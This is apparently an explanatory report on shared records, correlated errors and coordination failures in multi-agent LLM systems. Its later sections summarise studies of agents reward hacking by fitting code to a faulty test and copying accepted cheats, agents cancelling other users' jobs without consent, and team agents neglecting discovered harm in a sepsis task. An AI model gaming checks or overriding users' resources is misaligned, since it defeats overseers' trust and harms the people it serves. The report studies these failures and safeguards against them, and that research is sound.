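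Repairing the collisions made the results less accurate. The harness sent each faulty chain to every agent with a link on it, and each agent dropped its own link. The agents removed 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, although one well-chosen removal per conflict would have been enough. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general, so a harness may detect a conflict quickly but have no quick way to choose the best fix. Heng suggests testing other methods, such as removing the weakest link or letting one agent decide. Giving one agent the full view was the simplest and most accurate solution in these tasks, and it left no collisions. This isn't possible when the material is too large for one context or when privacy rules prevent one agent from seeing all of it.

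### Do shared definitions solve the problem?

Companies that sell data software often recommend a semantic layer, an authoritative description of what an organisation's terms mean and how to calculate its figures. It might specify that "revenue" means online sales without cancelled orders. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested such a description for Cube, which sells semantic layers. Three language models answered 100 questions about a retail database. They got 45.5% to 50.5% right with only the database's structure, and about 68% with a four-kilobyte document of definitions.

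So nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, even in a seller's own test. Rumiantsau and Fokeev also list larger gains from other sellers, including a rise from 53% to 100% in a Databricks test with only 15 questions. They advise readers to treat several of these figures as indications. Their survey also includes a more independent result, a 2024 study on data from the drug company Bayer. GPT-4's accuracy on 60 drug-safety questions rose from 8.3% to 78.3% when it was given a document of business definitions.

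Putting definitions in a prompt doesn't make a model obey the rules that go with them. In *GROUND* (2026), Pillai, a data engineer at the car-services company Cox Automotive, tested the effect of definitions separately from enforcement. With exact definitions but no enforced access policy, models calculated the right measures, but in 35% to 47% of questions they broke the rules on whose data a user could see. When code checked every query before running it, violations fell to zero on all four models tested. The same checks also scored the results, which partly explains the zeros, and the system used about five times as many tokens as plain querying. It still relied on the model to recognise when a user asked for a measure nobody had defined, and even the strongest model sometimes failed.

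Each of these tests used one model and one database, so they show that definitions help a model understand data, not that several agents come to share a meaning. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) tests shared meaning more directly. If one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases", both should apply "high-risk" to the same cases. The paper's method shows both agents a sample of cases and counts how often one says that a term applies and the other says it doesn't. The term passes only if the disagreement rate is low enough, after allowing for the size of the sample. For important decisions, the agents may use only terms that pass.

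The researchers tried this with two copies of a small model that they had trained to label online content differently. Only two of six terms passed, "benign" and "sensitive", and disagreement on 50 new cases fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. But the remaining vocabulary was much smaller and lacked terms such as "harmful" and "spam".

The method also approves terms for only two agents at a time. Suppose every verdict is yes or no, the first agent disagrees with the second on 5% of cases, and the second disagrees with the third on another 5%. The first and third may then disagree on 10%, and the agents at the ends of a longer chain can disagree even more, although every neighbouring pair has passed.

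## What happens when the shared fact is wrong?

Suppose the workshop's supplier quotes $84 a bracket and the pricing agent enters $48 in the shared record. PatchBoard's tests showed that a false claim can fit the schema. Every check passes because they all use the same wrong price. The approval agent approves it, the ordering agent orders ten brackets, and the ledger sets aside $480 for a bill that will come to $840.

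If each agent had read the supplier's email itself, one might have misread it, but the others would probably have disagreed, and that disagreement would have warned of the mistake. A shared record removes this warning because every agent works from the same reading of the email.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose three agents each look up a price separately, and each gets it wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. At least one is wrong 27% of the time, so they often disagree, but all three are wrong only once in a thousand times. If they instead share a single record that is wrong one time in a hundred, they never disagree, and all three have the right price 99% of the time. But all three are now wrong ten times as often as before, and nothing in their behaviour reveals the error.

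### Why more agents don't cancel a common error

Suppose n agents each estimate a delivery time, and someone averages the estimates. Each agent's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The sum of the errors has n variance terms of σ² and n(n − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

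[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding agents shrinks the second term, (1 − ρ)/n, but leaves ρ untouched. For nine agents:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Typical error, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11σ² | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.56σ² | 75% |
| 1 | σ² | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, nine agents are worth 1.8 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only two.

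A shared record and shared training both cause correlated errors. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models from different providers make correlated errors at rates above 60%, though that rate is not the same quantity as ρ. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that, because of such correlation, a weaker forecaster can sometimes contribute more to a group than a stronger one whose errors the group already has.

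### Why agents can rely too much on a public fact

Agents with their own evidence could in principle correct a wrong record. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) use an economic model to show why even agents that reason perfectly may not correct it enough.

In the model, every agent sees a public signal y about a true value θ, and agent i also sees a private signal xᵢ. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β. Each agent picks a number and loses points for missing the truth, with weight 1 − r, and for differing from the other agents, with weight r.

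An agent that cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). When agents also want to match one another, and each does the best it can given what the others do, that weight becomes

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

If the shared and private signals are equally precise, setting r = 0.5 raises the weight on the shared signal from one-half to two-thirds. Suppose a delivery will take 20 days, the shared record lists 26, and the agents' private estimates average 20. Agents that cared only about accuracy would settle on an average of 23 days. Agents with r = 0.5 settle on 24, and agents with r = 0.8 settle on 25.

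The agents rely on the record because it helps them predict each other. If the record and an agent's private signal are equally precise, the agent's best estimate of the delivery time gives its private signal a weight of one-half. That weight falls to one-quarter in its best estimate of what the others estimate, and to one-eighth in its best estimate of what they expect others to estimate. The more an agent cares about matching the group, the more these lower weights affect its decision.

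This is especially harmful for someone who uses the group's average. Averaging tends to cancel private errors but not the public error, so Morris and Shin find that such a person would want agents to give the public signal a weight of only α/(α + nβ). With nine agents and equally precise signals, that weight is one-tenth. If the agents give it a weight of two-thirds instead, the variance of the average's error is about 4.6 times as large.

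None of this means that the workshop should hide its records. A more precise public signal lowers the agents' overall welfare in the model only if r is above 0.5 and

β/α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r)).

The right-hand side is at least 8, so the condition holds only if each agent's private signal is more than eight times as precise as the public one. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argues for reasons like this that the model supports openness except in very special circumstances. Svensson also notes that when the two signals are equally precise, welfare is higher with the public signal than without it. In the example with r = 0.5, adding the public signal cuts the agents' average squared error by 44%, even though they overreact to it.

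The model fits AI agents best when they have some evidence of their own and a reason to agree, such as an instruction to reach consensus. Other parts of it fit badly:

- Its agents know how precise each signal is and calculate their best response. Language models may defer to a shared record for quite different reasons, such as a label that calls it authoritative.
- Its public signal is off by random noise that is as likely to be high as low. A superseded quote or an invented approval is wrong in a particular direction.
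- Matching brings its group no benefit, because one agent's gain is another's loss. In the workshop, a bracket has to fit the plate that another agent ordered, so agreement has value in itself.

The effect also reverses when agents gain by differing. If three agents are searching for suppliers and shouldn't all call the same one, in the model they will rely too much on their private information. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, study a wider class of economies and likewise find that a motive to match others makes actions more sensitive to public information and their total more volatile.

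When no agent has useful private information, a more accurate public signal always helps. Agents have no such information about the remaining budget, so the workshop has good reason to share it. A new supplier's reliability is different, because each agent may have seen something that the record lacks.

### Do agents with identical evidence follow one another?

Li and colleagues tested this on 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents collected in advance. Three agents, all running gpt-5.4-mini, forecast each question on their own, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. In the split arrangement, all three received the most relevant half of the documents, and the program divided the rest among them, so each agent also had documents the others lacked.

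The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Split evidence | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Same method, all evidence shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Standard debate, all evidence shared | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| Split evidence, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
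| Split evidence, forecasts exchanged without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| One agent with no documents | 0.201 | 66.7% |

After agents with identical documents read each other's answers, the variance between their forecasts fell by 90% to 92%, compared with 73% in the split arrangement. A random split didn't prevent this convergence, so it matters which documents the agents have in common.

The benefit of splitting is less certain than it looks in the table. Standard debate took a simple average of the final forecasts, while the split method gave more weight to forecasts near 0 or 1. When the split method also used a simple average, it scored 0.196, only slightly better than the debate's 0.202. Over three runs with the same model, the split method averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so chance could explain much of its lead over the version with all evidence shared.

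One question shows how splitting can help. It asked whether buyers had committed more than $1.8 billion to a sale of cryptocurrency tokens. A single agent with every document put the probability at 95%, swayed by reports of huge demand. In the split arrangement, the agents started at 86%, 12% and 3%. The two doubters cited a dashboard showing $1.39 billion, and the first agent then dropped to 11%. The correct answer was no. (It is a poor test of forecasting, because one agent had a page showing that the market had already settled on "no".)

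Dividing up a collection of documents can't correct an error that runs through all of them. Another question asked whether the cryptocurrency Ether would reach $4,600 within a certain week. Every relevant document put the peak at or below $4,591.44, so all three agents settled on a probability of 2%, but the answer was yes.

These results are compatible with the evacuation tasks described earlier, in which forced disclosure worked best. Agents that exchanged only numbers did worst here too, so private evidence still has to reach the group. But here each agent forms a view before it sees the others'.

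### How a wrong answer spreads

Agents also pick up errors from one another's messages. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) models this spread in a network where each agent is truthful, hallucinating (giving a wrong answer that its context doesn't support) or undecided.

The simplest version has only truthful and hallucinating agents. Let A be the chance that a hallucinating agent switches to the truth after an exchange, and B the chance that a truthful agent switches the other way. If A and B stayed fixed, the truthful share would settle at A/(A + B). With A = 0.3 and B = 0.1, for example, it would settle at 75%.

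But A and B depend on what an agent hears. Let q be the share of messages that come from truthful agents, and Φ(q) the share that would result once agents had responded to those messages, counting agents with more readers more heavily. The share then changes at the rate

dq/dt = Φ(q) − q,

and stops changing when Φ(q) = q. Under the paper's assumptions there is always such a resting point. There is only one if agents' sensitivity to their neighbours is low enough compared with how readily they switch. When agents copy each other strongly, the theorem no longer rules out several resting points, and an early error could then decide where the network ends up. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) extends the result to all three states, again under stated conditions.

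Jain and colleagues fitted the model to the first 150 exchanges in a network of 100 agents. Its predictions of the truthful share had a correlation of about 0.93 with the share observed afterward.

They then gave 100 agents, all copies of the small model Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice questions about books, news stories and recently changed facts. At least 35 agents had a passage containing the answer, while the others had wrong, incomplete or empty passages. After ten rounds on the questions about books, 54% of agents were truthful if they could send only their answers, and 70% if they could send 100 tokens of text. When agents sent only answers, the standard deviation was about 41 percentage points, which suggests that many networks ended up almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

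Giving the correct passage to influential agents raised the truthful share, while giving it to agents with few readers made little difference. Growing the network from 100 to 500 agents didn't raise the share. A follow-up, *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), similarly found that false information spreads further when it starts with influential agents.

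A shared record is like an agent whose output everyone reads, so checking what goes into it helps the workshop most. The experiments used small models and deliberately inserted false passages, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

Repetition makes the problem worse. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) presents a model in which confidence in unsupported claims grows as agents encounter them repeatedly. If three agents repeat the $48 price, a fourth may count them as three confirmations, even though all three copied the same entry.

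### Can provenance expose a bad fact?

Provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, lets code count sources instead of repetitions. If three notes all trace back to the pricing agent's entry, they count as one source. The harness could require a second source for large orders, such as the supplier's own price list, and stop the order if the two disagree. The price list would not be independent if the supplier generated it from the same faulty database as the quote.

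The harness has to record where each fact came from itself, because agents can get it wrong. *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) describes a team of coding agents that leave documents for later agents in a shared store. One agent began following an instruction because, in its words, "Phil decided" on it. Philip Ward had not decided this and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had apparently written it down, and Ward caught the error only because he happened to read the later agent's reasoning as it worked.

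Ward reports that this has happened a few times. Agents may question an outdated note, but they defer to one that credits a person. Accurate author labels would therefore help, but false ones do more damage than having no labels. A harness can prevent false labels by filling in the author's name itself and accepting human decisions only through a channel that agents can't write to.

Telling agents where information came from is a weaker safeguard than enforcing a rule about it. AAIF's *your agents memory is a software supply chain* reports tests at the company Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored context came from another agent cut one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

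A correctly recorded source also doesn't show that a fact is true or still applies. The agent memory system described in *TRACE* (2026) therefore stores a fact's validity period separately from its source.

### What happens after a fact expires or is withdrawn?

An expiry date limits how long a wrong fact can do harm. If every quote lapses after a week, the agents will stop placing orders based on the $48 price within a week, even if nobody notices the mistake. They may place several before then. Correct quotes will lapse too, so the agents will have to renew them.

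Systems also need to enforce expiry marks. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems for agents an old policy and its replacement. In one of nine scenarios, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000 and the new one forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question, passed the retrieved text to an agent and recorded what the agent did, repeating the test with nine models.

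No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two systems could return both the withdrawn policy and its replacement, though one needed a non-default setting to do so. In every scenario, both systems ranked the withdrawn policy higher, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The systems passed on the text of each policy but not its status, so the agents couldn't tell which policy was in force.

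Checking the source wouldn't have helped, because the old policy was the organisation's own. Shen and colleagues instead built a guard that checks a record's status whenever an agent reads it. The guard works where the memory system exposes that status or the retrieved facts visibly conflict. One system, Zep, internally marked records as withdrawn but didn't show the mark to applications, so they couldn't filter by it.

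### Can a correction reach every copy?

By the time the workshop discovers the $84 price, the wrong figure may be in the approval, the order, the ledger and a weekly spending summary, and correcting only the quote would leave those records wrong.

*MemTX* (2026) describes a way to trace and repair the effects of a wrong fact. Each record lists the records it came from, so the harness can start at the wrong fact and follow the links to everything derived from it. It revokes conclusions, sets summaries aside until it can rebuild them from sound sources, and reverses the actions that can be reversed. It can only log the actions that can't. If the supplier has already cut the steel, the workshop can see the problem in the log, but someone still has to call the supplier.

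The method misses any link that nobody recorded. *MAP-Graph* (2026) reduces this risk by linking each new note to every memory the agent had retrieved and every source it could see. When a source turns out to be bad, the system marks everything linked to it as less trustworthy. This may include a sound note, just because the agent that wrote it could also see the bad source.

Withdrawing a false fact should often bring the old one back. *MoM* (2026) gave memory systems an object's location, a mistaken update and then a message that the update was an error, without repeating the original location. Graphiti, one of the systems in the study of withdrawn policies, accepted the mistaken update in 135 of 140 cases. It still had the original location in every case but never restored it, because it stored the retraction as another fact. To recover the original fact, a system needs both the old value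 and an operation that reinstates it.

A derived fact can become wrong even if its sources haven't changed. If the workshop redefines "days" from calendar days to working days, every delivery date that an agent calculated under the old definition needs recalculating. *MemShift* (2026) therefore stores with each derived item the number of events in its sources, the version of the definition that applied, and the model or program that wrote it. A change in any of these marks the item as out of date. None of the three other portable memory formats it reviews records the version of a definition.

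Such maintenance is still uncommon. *MemDerive* (2026) found that current memory systems rarely update derived facts after implicit changes, and that they did worse on such facts than a search of the raw records. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in their survey.

### When should agents keep their evidence private?

Retraction starts only after someone notices a mistake. A harness can make mistakes easier to notice by hiding each agent's evidence and opinions from the others until all of them have committed to an answer. The workshop could ask two agents to estimate a delivery date from different sources, store both estimates, and only then show each agent the other's estimate and reasons. A large gap between the estimates would be a reason to investigate.

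*FACTS-MAS* (2026), a forecasting system, requires each agent to issue its own numerical forecast and compares that forecast with a simple reference before giving the agent any weight. This also catches agents that add nothing, which can go unnoticed in a shared discussion.

The delay suits estimates and judgements, but it would be a mistake for the budget or the current drawing version, because agents gain nothing from guessing those before they see the record. Delaying also takes more model calls. Li and colleagues made nine for each question across their two settings, which cost about three cents a question. Besides giving agents different evidence, it may help to use different models. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, discussion improved accuracy in groups of mixed models but not in groups of identical ones.

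### Can agents label their own reliability?

If an agent could reliably report how well grounded its answer is, the harness could keep poorly grounded answers out of the shared record. *Trustworthy Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes the Argent Signaling Protocol, which attaches a short machine-readable header to every answer. The header rates the answer's certainty, randomness and grounding in the source material, and it classifies the evidence behind each claim. A controller then uses the header to repair incomplete answers and stop ungrounded ones.

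The test used 27 questions about one licence agreement and three small models running locally. Across the 81 answers, the number that passed rose from 12 to 21:

| Model | Passed with ordinary prompts | Passed with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (0.8 billion parameters) | 3 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| SmolLM3 (3 billion) | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Dobby (8 billion) | 9 of 27 | 12 of 27 |

Even with the protocol, 60 of the 81 answers failed. The protocol was compared with ordinary prompts, so some of the gain may come from the chance to repair an answer rather than from the labels. A fairer test would give both versions the same number of attempts.

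In a second test, a separate program ran between an agent that retrieved information and another that made decisions. It blocked 24 of 27 outputs, and no ungrounded output got through. That is useful when a wrong answer would do serious harm, but a program that blocked everything would also let no ungrounded output through. Judging the labels would require knowing how often they matched the judgment of someone who hadn't seen them.

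Agents' confidence appears to be a partial guide to their accuracy. In the forecasting study, accuracy rose from 62.7% for the quarter of forecasts closest to 50% to 94.7% for the quarter furthest from it. But the three agents that confidently agreed on a 2% chance for Ether were wrong, because their documents were all wrong.

A grounding label doesn't reveal the error either, because it describes how well an answer matches its source. An agent that copies the incorrect $48 from the shared record can truthfully rate its answer as fully grounded.

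Labels are even less trustworthy when agents benefit from a high rating. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) argues that if agents compete for work by advertising their own reliability, honest agents can't be told apart from the rest, and the network gradually comes to favour those that confidently overstate their reliability. It proposes making the penalty for a false claim larger than the benefit, for example through reputation, but nobody has yet built the system and measured how large the penalty must be.

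A harness can rely less on such labels by checking what they refer to. If the pricing agent records a price of 48 and has to cite the line of the email that contains it, code can check that line, find "84" and reject the entry. The harness can also track how often each agent's high ratings turned out to be justified. If the supplier typed the wrong price in the email, though, the citation will still match, and the workshop will need another source to discover the error.

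## How well does the approach hold up in large groups and in real use?

Shared facts don't settle which agent should do what. Suppose the workshop's record shows that Hill Steel has brackets in stock, the entry is true and current, and every agent understands it in the same way. If nine agents are buying for nine projects, all nine may order from Hill Steel, which has enough for six, while another supplier with enough for two gets no orders.

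### When everyone acts on the same true fact

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) created this situation with nine agents and two simulated servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each agent had one job and one round left to finish it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A had just recovered from a failure, and a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable, but every agent also saw a record of a recent success there. The agents chose servers at the same time and couldn't see one another's choices.

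If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs, whereas all nine at A complete only six. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs on average. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and averaged 4.88.

All nine agents had the same prompt, so each chose A with the same probability. Even at the best possible probability, about 0.74, nine agents choosing independently would complete only 7.40 jobs on average. Telling two of the models how many agents were competing didn't reliably spread the agents out either.

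Giving the agents different inputs worked better. The researchers added a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for:

| Number in the prompt | Jobs completed, GPT-6.1 Sol | Jobs completed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same number for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

When all the agents in a group had the same number, they tended to react to it in the same way. When they had different numbers, their choices diverged, although the overall share of requests sent to A hardly changed. But Claude Haiku 5.5 sent every request to A whatever the number, and GPT-6 Luna barely responded to the number, so a designer can't count on this effect.

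A harness could divide the work more dependably by treating the eight places as a budget. It would reserve places at A until A was full, then places at B, and make the ninth agent wait. Whether that is worth building depends on how scarce the places are. With n jobs waiting, h rounds left and capacities a and b, the number of jobs lost when everyone chooses A is

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}.

That comes to two in the test, but zero if only six jobs are waiting or a second round remains. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly.

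### What changes as a group grows?

Sometimes a group has to agree on something that no record specifies, such as what to call a part. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how the outcome depends on the number of agents. In the study's game, two agents drawn at random from a group each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and play usually continues until the whole group uses one word. To simulate large groups, the researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

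Larger groups were more predictable. When groups based on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. In a very large group, chance averages out, and the share x_k of agents with a given memory k changes at the rate

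dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The equation has no random term, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

Testing one agent would not have revealed the group's result. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

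The game had no outside facts and no right answer, the researchers chose word pairs that were especially sensitive to bias, and the models are now old. The game is therefore weak evidence about agents that work from a shared record. It is still a reason for the workshop to write its conventions into the schema instead of letting them emerge, and to test a team at the size it plans to run.

### Can a rejected cheat still spread?

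A shared record also lets agents see how their teammates work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they pick up reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A program then accepted every submission that passed the visible tests. This check was deterministic and ran exactly as coded, but it rejected correct code and accepted code written to fit the faulty test.

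Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of those that saw an accepted cheat in it, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests, a flawed check, would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

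Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. When the record noted that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheat, nearly always with a rejection beside it, and 59 of 172 (34%) still cheated.

According to Vaid, agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Vaid's other explanation is that the record showed agents how to pass a faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents could still see how a cheat worked after it was rejected.

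A cheat that a check rejects still has no effect. But if the check misses one cheat in a hundred, nearly five times as many cheats would get through if the share of agents cheating rose from 7% to 34%.

A harness could therefore keep rejected proposals out of other agents' contexts and send the reason for the rejection only to the agent that made the proposal. This is a plausible precaution, but Vaid leaves to future research whether removing rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

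Warnings from honest agents worked best before the record showed a cheat as accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so starting each task with a new context may reduce the carryover.

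Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after a planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread in a large network.

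Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how models rank may depend on the task.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

An agent can also see a problem and leave it for someone else to fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

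No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to favour. In each team, a project manager divided the program among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Neither a model's strength nor its behaviour as a single agent predicted how a team would behave.

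In the transcripts, agents in teams tested the complete program less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they did discover, which may help explain the gap. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task.

The researchers tried several changes to the teams. This table gives the average gain on the sepsis task across the five models:

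| Arrangement | Cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 points |
| Team with a designated safety lead | +26.4 points |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | +31.8 points |
| Single agent | +24.1 points |

The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant. The specification and the lead each helped some models more than others, and only using both reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Even then, teams of Claude Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind on the news task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

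The safety lead was one of the coders and had authority to change any file. Teams with a lead tested and repaired the complete program more often. The specification seems to have made each coder more cautious about its own part, but it did not increase testing and repair of the complete program.

The specification is a shared fact, but it was not enough on its own. The lead agent resembles the owner of a rule, but it is a language model and can make mistakes. A harness could add a deterministic check that runs the finished program on patients with known diagnoses and blocks its release if it misses too many diagnoses. Someone would first have to decide whether to relax the 95% target or the $1,000 limit, because a check that enforced both would block every program.

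### When each agent serves a different person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that, unlike the sepsis teams, had no common task. Each agent served a different user, but all drew on the same resource. Across 77 scenarios, the paper compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that handled all the users' requests.

In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight budget for AI use. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value with messaging and 7% without it, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. Agents from the GPT and Qwen families also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

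Letting agents message each other didn't always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and find new times for the patients they displaced. All of them could read shared patient notes. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time with only the notes and the calendar, and 69.5% when they could also message each other.

Missing facts explained only part of the clinic's failures. When information about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams still failed to book some urgent patients in time. In 80% of these failures, one agent had every fact about the patient's urgency by the end. Telling agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's success rate was 84.3%.

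A deterministic check improved results in group orders and bookings. In each run, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the run succeeded if the final order respected it. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of runs. In many of the others, the agent acted on out-of-date information while the correction was still in its inbox.

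The researchers took runs that had failed and repeated them with different safeguards:

| Change for the repeat | Request respected, Opus 5 | Request respected, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The check on unread messages only compares the messages that have arrived with those the agent has read, as a version check does for records, so it doesn't need to interpret any request. The results support such checks, and they come from different researchers, tasks and models than Heng's. The percentages apply only to runs that had failed once, and over a quarter of those runs failed again. Agents also don't always respect requests they have read. In ordinary team runs where the request was in the ordering agent's context, the final order respected it only 56% to 68%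 of the time.

### What do organisations use today?

Experiments with hundreds of agents go well beyond ordinary practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, describes the market based on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups. Organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding tools that divide a job among helpers. Customer-facing systems usually had narrow roles. One agent handed a request to another without back-and-forth discussion, and often only one was active at a time. The receiving agent got the whole original context, sometimes with a structured summary, which left little room for misunderstanding.

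InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* presents a design for a more demanding job, drafting suspicious activity reports. Banks file these with the authorities when they suspect crimes such as money laundering. The design grounds the drafts in a knowledge graph, a store of facts and the relationships between them. Two layers of automated judges evaluate the drafts, and people stay involved. Before a new version goes live, it has to pass a release gate that includes tests on a "golden dataset" of cases with agreed answers.

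The gate protects against a change that makes the system worse on known cases. A golden dataset can't guarantee the "zero-hallucination compliance" that InfoQ describes as the aim, because a new case may differ from every stored one. The facts in the graph also have to be right.

A schema can reveal gaps that a reader would miss. When engineers at Microsoft (2026) asked a language model for structured output from a single prompt, their validation program found that the output was readable JSON but didn't reliably contain the required content. The model had dropped information without warning, so the engineers examined individual fields to decide where in the process to use a model.

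Cognizant's *How to Make Agent Networks Reliable* (2026) describes tests of a network that answers questions about an airline's policies. A front agent sends each question to specialist agents on topics such as carry-on bags, which answer from stored documents. Cognizant asked the same questions repeatedly, since the network could answer correctly once and wrongly the next time. It measured how often the answers were correct and how long they took. The company built both the network and the framework it runs on, so it has an interest in the result.

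Testing revealed ordinary faults in the inputs. The stored documents still contained menus and cookie notices from their source website. The front agent chose specialists by their descriptions, but "handles baggage related queries" didn't make clear which one handled bags damaged on a trip. Cognizant cleaned the documents and wrote descriptions that also listed what each specialist didn't cover. It then told agents exactly which tool to call, forbade them to paraphrase policies, and put the most important rules at both the beginning and end of their instructions. Cognizant credits this repetition with the last improvement, from 90% to 95%.

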